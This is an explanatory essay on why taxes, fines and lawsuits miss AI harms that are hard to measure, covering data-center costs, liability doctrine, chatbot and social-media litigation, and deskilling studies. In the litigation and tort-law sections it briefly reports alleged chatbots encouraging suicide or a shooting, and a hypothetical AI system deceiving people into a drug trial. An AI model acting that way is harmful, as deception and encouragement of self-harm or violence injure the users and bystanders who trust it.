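# AI harms that taxes, fines and liability miss because they are hard to measure

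## What taxes, fines and lawsuits need to measure

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that its price does not reflect. The classic example is factory smoke, which the economist Arthur Pigou used in the early twentieth century to argue that a tax could correct what the market leaves out. For AI, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of AI-driven social media that polarizes opinion and distorts an election, which also affects people who never used the app.

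An internality is a cost that people impose on themselves and overlook when they choose. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of a language model user who likes how little effort it takes today and neglects what years of reliance may do to memory and engagement. This example and the earlier one illustrate definitions, and neither includes a measurement of the harm.

Buyers who expect a product to harm them will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to fix the problem. That reason disappears when buyers overlook the harm and pay full price. This is why, in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, internalities (harms to themselves that users overlook) create a wider gap between what is profitable for the developer and what is good for society than externalities do.

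### The tax

Suppose the buyer of the qth unit of an AI service would pay up to 100 − q for it, so the tenth buyer would pay up to 90 and the sixtieth up to 40. Each unit costs 40 to supply and does 20 of damage to outsiders. Competition pushes the price down to 40, so sellers sell 60 units.

The fiftieth unit is worth 50 to its buyer and costs 40 to supply, so the buyer and seller together gain 10. Outsiders lose 20, so the sale leaves society 10 worse off overall. Every unit past the fortieth also causes a net loss, which rises from zero at unit 40 to 20 at unit 60. The loss averages 10 over those 20 units, for a total of 200.

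A tax of 20 per unit removes this loss. It raises the seller's cost per unit to 60, so the price rises to 60 and buyers purchase only 40 units. Those units still do 800 of damage, but each is worth more to its buyer than it costs everybody else. The tax also raises 800, but Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that this money reaches the people harmed only if the law earmarks it for them.

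In general, let P(q) be what the buyer of unit q would pay, c the cost of supplying each unit and D(q) the total damage to others. Welfare is highest where P(q) = c + D′(q), where D′(q) is the marginal external damage, the harm to others from one more unit. Under a tax of t per unit, buyers stop where P(q) = c + t. They therefore stop at the best quantity if t equals the marginal external damage at that quantity. A tax set this way is called a Pigouvian tax. The arithmetic would be the same if the damage of 20 fell on the buyers themselves and they overlooked it.

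When damage per unit is constant, as in this example, the government only needs to know the number of units and the damage each one does. It can ignore what the service is worth to anyone and what it costs to make, because buyers and sellers work that out for themselves. The hard part is measuring the damage, which is 20 per unit here.

### Paying after the event

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, and a fine is a payment to the state for breaking a rule or doing damage. Either can create the same incentive as the tax. A seller who expects to pay 20 in damages later for each unit will treat that 20 as a cost now and cut sales to 40.

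To set a tax properly, the state must estimate the risk of harm in advance, whereas a court deciding liability only has to measure harm that has occurred. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) compares the two using oil tankers. The risk of a spill depends on the hull, the crew and the coastline, and no practical tax accounts for all of these. In the paper's model, the best tax rate is the average expected harm per unit of activity, which is too high for the safer ships and too low for the dangerous ones. The tax also gives no one a reason to hire a pilot boat, since it is the same with or without one.

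Liability is also weakened because many injurers are never sued. If victims of our imaginary AI service recover damages for only half the harm, the seller expects to pay 10 per unit and sells 50 units, which leaves 50 of the original loss of 200. One remedy is to divide the payment by the chance of having to make it, so that a seller who causes harm of 20 and has a one-in-four chance of being sued pays 80 when sued. Shavell notes that this remedy is limited because the larger payment may exceed everything the injurer owns.

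Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution*, conjectures that taxes suit pollution of the air and large bodies of water, where one firm's discharge does about as much harm as another's and nobody can prove which firm caused the harm, while liability suits most accidents. He suggests that this partly explains why corrective taxes are rare outside pollution. Many harms that people attribute to AI fit neither description well. Like pollution, they are hard to trace to a source, but the harm per unit probably varies a great deal, since one conversation with a chatbot may do no damage and another may do a lot.

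A tax can also be charged after the harm has happened. Guerreiro and colleagues distinguish ex ante taxes, which a regulator sets on the damage it expects, from ex post taxes on the damage that occurs. An ex post tax is in effect liability paid to the treasury. In their model, it works perfectly if the developer and regulator agree about the risks, but not if the developer is more optimistic. A seller who believes the damage is 5 per unit, when it is really 20, will expect to pay 5 per unit and sell 55 units.

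An ex ante tax replaces the seller's estimate with the regulator's. This helps but still falls short in the model, because the right rate depends on the developer's private beliefs about its own exposure to the harm and about how much a limited trial would reveal. Optimistic developers should pay more, so a developer who knows this will claim to be pessimistic.

### Five requirements

Between them, these remedies need five pieces of information.

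1. The amount of the activity. A tax per unit needs a unit, such as a kilowatt-hour, a subscription or a token (the fragment of text in which language models read and write).
2. A baseline, meaning what would have happened without the AI system. Faivre and Cen cite the utility AEP Ohio, which told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of data centers. Working out how large a part is the baseline problem.
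3. A causal link to a payer. For a tax, an average link will do: so much damage per ton of carbon, whoever emits it. For a lawsuit, the link has to run from this firm to this injury.
4. An identified victim. Only lawsuits need one, because someone has to sue.
5. A money value. A legislature can avoid this by fixing a flat fine, but then the size of the fine has no particular connection to the size of the harm.

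No single remedy needs all five. For example, a lawsuit doesn't require a count of the activity, and a tax doesn't require a victim. A baseline is harder to avoid, because matching the payment to the harm requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

### Electricity and water, the easy case

Data centers' use of electricity and water meets these requirements about as well as any AI harm does. Utilities already meter both resources, both have a price, and the operator has an account and an address. Virginia's legislature has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data-center electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen.

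Official estimates already exist for who causes some costs. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid across a large multi-state region of the United States, holds auctions to secure reserve power for future years. In July, Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the latest auction's costs to data centers, and nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges over four auctions. The share depends heavily on which costs are counted. A month later, the monitor put data-center load at 9% of PJM's wholesale power costs so far in 2026 (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). That percentage covers the whole wholesale bill for part of one year, while the earlier share covers only reserve capacity.

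A household's loss cannot be traced to a particular data center. In *Data centers and your electric bills*, written for an Illinois consumer group, Sherman (2026) warns residents that blocking a local data center will not protect their bills, because capacity auctions spread costs over several states. PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–2025 to $329.17 for 2026–2027, and customers far from any data center are paying it. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026) describes PJM's August proposal for a registry of new customers that need 50 megawatts or more, which would help state regulators decide who should bear the cost.

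Some of the damage also comes from electricity that nobody has used. Utilities build for forecast demand, and if a data center uses less than planned, regulators may let them recover the cost from other customers. In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it had cut data centers from the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). A tax on kilowatt-hours would miss this cost. Ohio's regulators addressed it with a tariff that makes large data centers pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, whether or not they use it.

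Faivre and Cen add two difficulties. First, AI's share of a data center's activity is hard to determine, because the center also serves email, video and search. It is also unclear whether search traffic that later becomes training data should count as AI use. Second, a gallon of water drawn in a dry region does more harm than one drawn in a wet region, so a uniform rate is wrong nearly everywhere.

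When extra demand raises the price of electricity, other customers lose and power producers gain, and economists do not normally count that transfer as external damage. They do count uncompensated emissions and grid upgrades that a utility charges to the wrong customers. A household's higher bill mixes transfers with external damage, so even a perfectly measured bill would not give the rate for a Pigouvian tax.

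### The 2026 debate on taxing AI

Proposals to tax AI multiplied during 2026. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) lists options ranging from data-center water fees to levies on robotaxis. Progressives in Congress floated plans including token taxes and an excise on data-center energy, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes his bill, which would tax large AI companies on their token sales or their AI revenue, whichever is higher, raise the rate if unemployment rises, and use the money to pay for public jobs.

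Most of the debate over taxing AI is about revenue and jobs. A tax meant to raise money is easier to design than a Pigouvian one because its base has to be something officials can count, but doesn't have to track harm. Even counting is contentious. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked what counts as one robot and how anyone would identify one token. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would tax AI services when consumers buy them and leave computing hardware untaxed, since they expect a tax on productive equipment to slow economic growth. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) opposes any tax specifically on AI use.

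Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, see a conflict between reducing AI use and raising revenue. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. The extent of the conflict depends on how buyers respond to the tax. In the worked example above, revenue peaks at 900 with a tax of 30, which halves sales, while the tax that corrects the harm is 20 and raises 800. The two rates are close only because of the numbers chosen for the example, and a finance ministry seeking the 900 has no reason to measure the harm.

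Faivre and Cen do start from the damage. They list eight harms or risks and give the measurement problem of each. Set against the five requirements, their entries come out roughly like this:

| Harm or risk | What is hard to measure | Weakest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water demand | AI's share of data-center use; local grid and water conditions | Amount, money value |
| Replacement of workers | Displacement as against assistance or ordinary productivity growth | Baseline |
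| Emissions, resource use and hardware waste | AI's part in wider environmental damage, which varies by place and energy source | Causal link |
| Misinformation | Which output, platform or later decision did the harm | Causal link |
| Discrimination | Individual cases, and the system behind each | Victim, causal link |
| Loss of privacy | Who has suffered it, and what it is worth | Victim, money value |
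| Cyberattacks | Which capabilities attackers will exploit | Expected harm, before any misuse |
| Catastrophe | Probability and size | Expected harm |

The table has no separate row for lost skills or political polarization. It lists damage to shared knowledge only under misinformation, as eroded trust in shared sources of information.

The entries also differ in kind, and people on both sides of the tax debate tend to conflate three claims about them. The first is that nobody has measured the harm yet. This is largely true of AI's share of data-center electricity, and better metering and reporting rules could narrow the gap. The second, stronger claim is that nobody could measure the harm at reasonable cost. This is plausible for misinformation, because an investigator would have to trace a false sentence from a model through several retellings to somebody's bad decision, and repeat this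 for millions of cases. The third is that the harm should not have a price at all. Faivre and Cen suggest this about privacy loss and discrimination because a price can turn a violation into something a firm may buy, an objection that better data would not answer.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. A number may be missing only because nobody has paid for the study, and its absence does not mean the damage is zero. But a government that waits for the number sets the tax at zero in the meantime. In the worked example, a zero tax costs 200, and so would a tax of 20 on a product that turned out to be harmless.

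## Why some harms cannot be taxed or taken to court

A harm is hard to tax or sue over when it affects each of many people only slightly, when it appears years after the conduct that caused it, or when many firms cause it together. A gradual loss of writing skill among chatbot users would have all three features.

### How each requirement fails

Developers already bill by the token, which makes AI use look easy to count. But a tax based on that count helps only if harm rises with use, and harm varies widely from one conversation to the next. Delayed harms may also depend on years of accumulated use. The thousandth hour might do more harm than the first, or the first fifty hours might do all of the harm. A tax office also has no purchases to count when someone runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer.

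As a technology spreads, researchers lose the baseline they need to measure its effects. Once nearly every student uses a chatbot, few non-users are left for comparison, and those few are likely to be unusual in other ways. If the effect takes ten years to appear, schools and jobs will also have changed in the meantime. Courts face the same problem in individual cases. According to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*, social media companies and the teenagers suing them argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. A violent home might account for some or all of a teenager's depression, and nobody can observe how the same teenager would have fared without the app.

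The causal link is hardest to establish when several firms contribute to a harm. Suppose a student relies on four chatbots during a degree and ends up unable to write an essay alone. Courts normally ask whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and each developer can reply, perhaps truthfully, that the other three chatbots would have had the same effect. Sometimes the victim doesn't know that AI was involved. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses a model to steal someone's bank login. A tax doesn't require proof of what caused each injury, but the government still has to know the average rate of harm.

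A harm can be spread so thinly across millions of people that nobody sues. If ten million people each lose $30, the total is $300 million, but none of them will hire a lawyer over $30. A class action, in which one lawsuit represents everybody, solves this when the losses arise in the same way and are easy to calculate, as with an overcharge on a phone bill. It works badly when each person's loss depends on how they used the product and what else was going on in their life. Some harms, such as damage to an election, can't be broken down into individual losses at all.

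Delay can also change the money value of a harm severalfold. A loss of $1,000 thirty years from now is worth about $412 today at a discount rate of 3% a year, and about $131 at 7%. Two economists who agree on the damage but use different discount rates could therefore recommend taxes that differ by a factor of about three.

### What a wrong tax costs

A government that cannot measure the damage can still guess. In the earlier example, each further unit was worth 1 less to its buyer than the one before. Call that drop b, the slope of demand. If the true damage is D per unit and the tax is t, sales miss the best quantity by (t − D)/b units, ignoring the sign. The mistake costs almost nothing on the unit nearest the best quantity and t − D on the furthest, so the average is half of t − D. Multiplying the two gives

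loss = (t − D)² / 2b

Doubling the error quadruples the loss. A steeper slope reduces it, because buyers who respond little to price change their behavior little when the tax is wrong. With b = 1, the losses are:

| Tax per unit | True damage 0 | True damage 20 | True damage 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 20 | 200 | 0 | 800 |
| 30 | 450 | 50 | 450 |
| 60 | 1,800 | 800 | 0 |

A tax of 20 causes a loss of 200 if the product is harmless. If the product does 60 of damage per unit, the tax causes a loss of 800, which is less than half the loss without a tax.

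Uncertainty about the damage is therefore a poor reason for a zero tax. If damages of 0 and 60 are equally likely, the average loss is 900 with no tax, 500 with a tax of 20, and 450 with a tax of 30, the average of the two possible damages. No other single rate gives a smaller average loss. But the government needs some basis for the odds, and it may not have one for an effect that nobody has studied.

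Better research on the average harm doesn't help much if harm varies widely between uses. Suppose a company sells the service in three markets, each with the demand in the example. The service is harmless in two of them and does 60 of damage per unit in the third, so the average damage is 20. With no tax, the total loss is 1,800, all of it in the third market. A tax of 20 in every market reduces that loss to 800 but creates a loss of 200 in each harmless market, for a total of 1,200. Taxing at the exact average therefore recovers only a third of the original loss, and recovering the rest requires knowing which uses do the damage.

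### When lawsuits work better than rules

Liability can in principle make that distinction, since only the harmful uses lead to lawsuits. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

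Lawsuits work better than rules when firms know more than officials, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to act on what it knows. Lawsuits also tend to cost less, since a court deals only with the accidents that happen, while an inspector has to visit everyone. Rules work better when those who cause harm cannot pay for it or can expect not to be sued.

A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide looks like a case for liability on most of these counts. The developer has the conversation logs and its own test results, a large developer can pay, and the family has a strong reason to sue. When the harm is a slow decline in users' skills, the developer has a much smaller advantage in knowledge, because it can see what people type but not how well they would write without the tool five years later. Few people would sue over such a decline. A regulator would struggle too,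 and might spend a great deal supervising a harm that turns out to be small.

Larger awards can make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit, as the previous section showed for a one-in-four chance of suit. The required award grows quickly as that chance falls. If only 2% of harms lead to payment, a $2 million harm requires a $100 million award, because 2% of $100 million is $2 million. But Weil (2024) acknowledges in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that US courts resist punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, and that they normally require malice or recklessness.

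If a court awarded the $100 million against a firm worth $30 million, the firm could lose only $30 million. With a 2% chance of paying, its expected payment is $600,000, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing a $2 million harm. For the incentive to work in full, the firm's assets must be at least the harm divided by the chance of paying. For a $1 billion harm and a 2% chance of paying, that is $50 billion. Large technology companies could pay that, but many firms that build products on their models could not.

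A firm that already expects a ruinous judgment may behave worse than one with no liability at all. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a developer that learns it has caused an enormous harm and, while the case is pending, takes bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Setting the multiplier also requires knowing the chance of payment. If that chance is really 1% rather than 2%, the right award is $200 million, and if nobody will ever sue, no award is large enough.

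### What a plaintiff has to prove

In an ordinary American negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused an injury, and how large the loss was. In a product liability case, the plaintiff can prove that the product was defective instead of proving carelessness. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product.

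Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. It covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so someone defrauded by an AI sales agent might have no claim against the developer, even if the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan proposes extending the developer's duty to cases where a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. That would cover fraud, but it probably wouldn't cover skills people lose by relying on a model, because a human assistant who wrote all of somebody's letters for ten years would have committed no tort.

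Proving carelessness is also difficult when the product works as intended, because courts generally ask narrow questions about care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needed to be so big. By the same logic, a court might ask whether a developer tested its homework helper properly, but probably not whether it should have offered one at all. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide, but a chatbot that writes a good essay on request has not malfunctioned.

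Courts usually require that the harm was foreseeable as well as caused by the defendant, and another person's decision may break the causal connection. In a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If developers can defend themselves this way over one user's crime, they can do so far more easily when a model's output reaches an election through thousands of people who each chose to repeat it.

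Courts are more flexible about the size of the loss. Juries regularly put figures on pain and grief, although no market sets a price for either. But courts need a particular person who suffered the loss.

### Standing and fixed damages

To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must first show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy. The leading modern case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in 2021. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked thousands of people's files with a misleading alert that their names might match a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. Of the 8,185 people in the class, the Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to outside businesses during the period in question could claim damages. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files.

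The ruling makes it difficult to sue over delayed harms in federal court. Plaintiffs cannot seek damages for a risk alone, though they may be able to seek an order to stop the conduct if the danger is close enough. A radiologist who has become worse at reading scans without AI but has lost no job or income is in a similar position to the people whose alerts stayed in the file. An older rule excludes grievances that a plaintiff shares equally with the general public, which probably describes most complaints about polarization. State courts set their own rules and can allow more of these suits.

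The law behind the TransUnion case lets consumers claim between $100 and $1,000 for a willful violation without proving what it cost them. Legislators have proposed similar sums for AI. Ramakrishnan cites a 2026 Florida bill that would let minors and their guardians sue the operators of companion chatbots for up to $10,000 per violation. With fixed damages, plaintiffs don't have to put a figure on their loss, but in federal court they must still show a concrete injury, and the sum may be far from the true harm. If a violation costs the typical user $200, a $10,000 payment is fifty times too high, and the firm may withdraw a useful product. The same payment is only a tenth of what it should be if the true cost is $100,000.

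### When the plaintiff cannot identify the firm

California's Supreme Court divided liability among many possible defendants in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* in 1980. The plaintiff had developed a tumor years after her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not prove which one had supplied her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market and made each one responsible for damages in proportion to its sales, so a firm with 10% of sales would pay 10% of the award.

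Market-share liability worked for DES because the pills were essentially identical, so sales were a fair measure of the danger each company had created. Most courts have refused to extend it to products that vary more. Chatbots differ in their training and safeguards, and a company's most popular chatbot may be its safest. Courts would also need proof that this type of product caused the injury. The plaintiff in *Sindell* relied on medical evidence connecting DES with a particular kind of tumor. A decline in critical thinking has many ordinary causes, and no distinctive symptom links it to AI.

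### The new European rules

The European Union has made some of these steps easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

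The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, and it excludes purely professional property and data. Personal injury includes medically recognized psychological harm, so a user with depression can claim, but one who has become worse at mental arithmetic probably cannot. Loss of privacy, discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify by themselves. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge. The directive helps people who have a recognized injury but cannot explain how a model works. It does not cover thinly spread harms that cause no individual injury.

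### What the lawsuits have produced so far

The chatbot cases that have gone furthest in court involve identified people with severe injuries. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against a companion-chatbot company. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones, according to Ramakrishnan. As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the harm or how much the harm was worth in damages.

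OpenAI faces many more suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted 13 new complaints on two days in October, five of them from private plaintiffs. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs. The courts have combined many of the earlier private cases into a single California proceeding.

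The other eight complaints came from state attorneys general, who cite harm to critical thinking as one example. But their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. To win on that charge, a state has to prove that the company misled people. It probably doesn't need to find anyone whose thinking declined or measure the decline. State officials can act where no private plaintiff exists, but the penalty for a misleading statement may have little to do with how much the product harmed its users.

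Social media litigation is further along and shows how such cases might develop. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, and a judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta then appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

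Most of the cases that followed ended before a jury could decide them. A Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta in July, days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had all settled (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In the next two cases, all four companies settled with the teenage plaintiffs on confidential terms (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). Other firms therefore learn little about what a similar harm would cost them.

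The largest payment came in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026). Just before the trial, Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial* had called the states' case a potential trillion-dollar one. The settlement is less than 2% of a trillion dollars and about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. It reflects what the two sides would accept to avoid a verdict, and none of these figures is an estimate of the harm to teenagers.

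Meta also agreed to change its products. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists a hard cap on children's daily use, an end to push notifications during weekday school hours, and stronger age checks. These changes take effect even if no one ever measures how much harm the old design did.

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the causal claim on which the verdicts rest. But a jury decides whether a product more likely than not harmed one particular person, while much of the research estimates an average effect across thousands of users, so a product could harm a few people badly and still have an average effect close to zero. A jury could also compensate a sympathetic plaintiff for harm the product did not cause.

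### Should tort law be the main way to govern AI?

Legal scholars disagree about how much of AI governance to leave to tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Weil wants it to be the main part. He sees the basic problem as an externality, since developers don't bear the risks they create, and the standard answer is to make them pay. Like Shavell, he would tax pollution that is hard to trace, such as carbon dioxide, whose damage per ton is roughly known. With AI, by contrast, he expects that officials will struggle to estimate how much risk a developer's decision adds, but that investigators should usually be able to trace harm to a particular system after it happens.

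Weil focuses mostly on large accidents and misuse, including catastrophes that no company could pay for. To cover the risk of such catastrophes, he proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In his example, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial, and 100 of them suffer harm worth $100,000 each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, and each plaintiff would receive a further $20 million.

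This scheme relies on small accidents being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with ten, they could cover only up to ten times that amount. The scheme is even less suited to gradual harms, which may never produce an accident that anyone notices.

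Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a smaller role, mainly as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement to it afterwards. They value its flexibility and think companies would find it harder to influence dozens of state courts than one agency. Their objections concern causation, harms larger than a company's assets, victims scattered across jurisdictions, and cases that can take years or decades. They also worry that the firms most willing to release dangerous models will be those that wrongly believe their models are safe. Weil would address this overconfidence by requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious insurer has to agree before a release.

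His best reply is that a jury has information a regulator lacks. A regulator deciding how strict to be must estimate the risk, at least implicitly, before a system is released, while a jury estimates it after a specific system has failed in a specific way. This argument works well for accidents, which reveal something when they happen. It has little force for harms that never produce a lawsuit, since no jury ever assesses them.

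Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's coauthors, has since become more doubtful about relying on liability. In 2024, he wrote that it might be too early for detailed regulation and that tort law should take the lead. He now considers regulation before release urgent, because dangerous capabilities are emerging and liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their own products. Their reluctance to investigate is especially a problem for harms that are hard to measure. Developers hold usage records that outside researchers would need, and a company that studies whether its product weakens its users' skills may produce evidence for people who sue it.

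The two sides agree that tort law handles diffuse harms poorly. Van der Merwe and colleagues say it is poorly equipped to deal with election interference or damage to the information environment. Weil counts political disinformation and election interference among "legally noncompensable harms" and accepts that other policies would have to deal with them, though he doubts the problem is large. Even if Weil is right about catastrophes, polarization could still need a different remedy.

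### Is AI too big to regulate?

Potts (2025), in *Governing Hyperobjects*, makes a more radical argument that would rule out most of those other remedies as well. He claims that conventional regulation of AI is bound to fail, whether through taxes, liability or rules set in advance. He borrows the term "hyperobject" from the philosopher Timothy Morton, who uses it for things spread so widely across time and space that people only ever encounter parts of them. Global warming is the standard example. Potts argues that a regulator needs to stand outside the thing it controls and have a workable model of it, and that both are impossible for AI. He instead recommends shared governance through rules written into the technology itself, such as programmable contracts.

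The argument describes a real difficulty. Nobody can observe everything AI does to a society, and there is no longer a society without AI to compare it with. But a regulator doesn't need to observe everything, because most proposed rules apply to particular AI systems or the companies that sell them, and Potts concedes that any particular system is easy to identify and regulate.

Morton's own examples also count against the strong conclusion. Governments have regulated some causes of global warming for decades, and emissions from the power stations and factories in the European Union's carbon market have fallen by roughly half since 2005. Not all of that fall is due to the market, and the planet is still warming, so regulation has only partly succeeded. Morton's list of possible hyperobjects also includes the Florida Everglades. Florida requires farms upstream to cut the phosphorus in their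 runoff, and officials check by sampling the water as it leaves the farming area. In both cases, regulators set a rule for something they could measure, without a complete model of the climate or the wetland.

A regulator can also be part of the system it regulates. Potts explains feedback control with the example of a central bank that watches inflation and adjusts interest rates. The bank is part of the economy it tries to steer, and its models are often wrong, but it can still respond because statisticians publish a price index every month. Potts's own alternative would need a similar measure, since a programmable contract can only respond to information that somebody supplies.

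Regulation by feedback fails if the regulator has no evidence of harm to respond to, or if the evidence arrives too late. Having that evidence depends on whether anyone measures the particular harm, not on the size of AI as a whole. For lost skills, for example, someone has to test people without the AI tool.

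## Lost skills: what has been measured and what has not

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, as when a doctor can no longer spot growths unaided because software has been pointing them out. A student who has a chatbot write every essay may instead never learn to write one. Researchers can compare the doctor with her own earlier record, but the student has none, so they need to compare the student with others who learned without the tool. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns against confusing the two comparisons. Someone who learns less with AI than a classmate learns without it may still have improved.

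Both losses show up only when people do a task without the tool. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 adults solve logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help for some, then alone again. When the researchers predicted final performance from the middle phase, they overestimated the people who had used AI by 0.22 correct answers per minute, or about 6%, and underestimated everyone else. A school or employer that sees only finished work is likely to misjudge people's skills in the same way.

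### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals commonly track the share of procedures in which a doctor finds at least one, a routine measure of performance that most skills lack. Researchers can use it to compare doctors' performance before and after the introduction of AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

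*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that detection without AI fell after four Polish centers introduced it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in a trial at three Norwegian clinics.

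| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2021 to March 2022 | November 2021 to June 2025 |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unassisted procedures | 795 before AI, 648 after | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the "after" measurement | AI-free days, while doctors used AI on other days | After doctors stopped using AI |
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp (growth) of 5 mm or more |
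| Detection rate | 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, with 95% confidence interval | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76–1.12). Inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The odds of a detection are the share of procedures with a detection divided by the share without one. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds fell, and the confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

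The Polish fall of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Other changes at the centers are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its national screening program on 1 January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the three months after they began using AI, up from 795 in the three months before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

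The patients differed too. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger patients have fewer. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age. But they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so if the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, they seem to have missed mostly the less dangerous ones.

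The Norwegian trial has different weaknesses. An average of 17 months passed between the inexperienced doctors' first and last phases, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Neither study included a group of doctors who never used AI, which would have shown how detection rates were changing without it.

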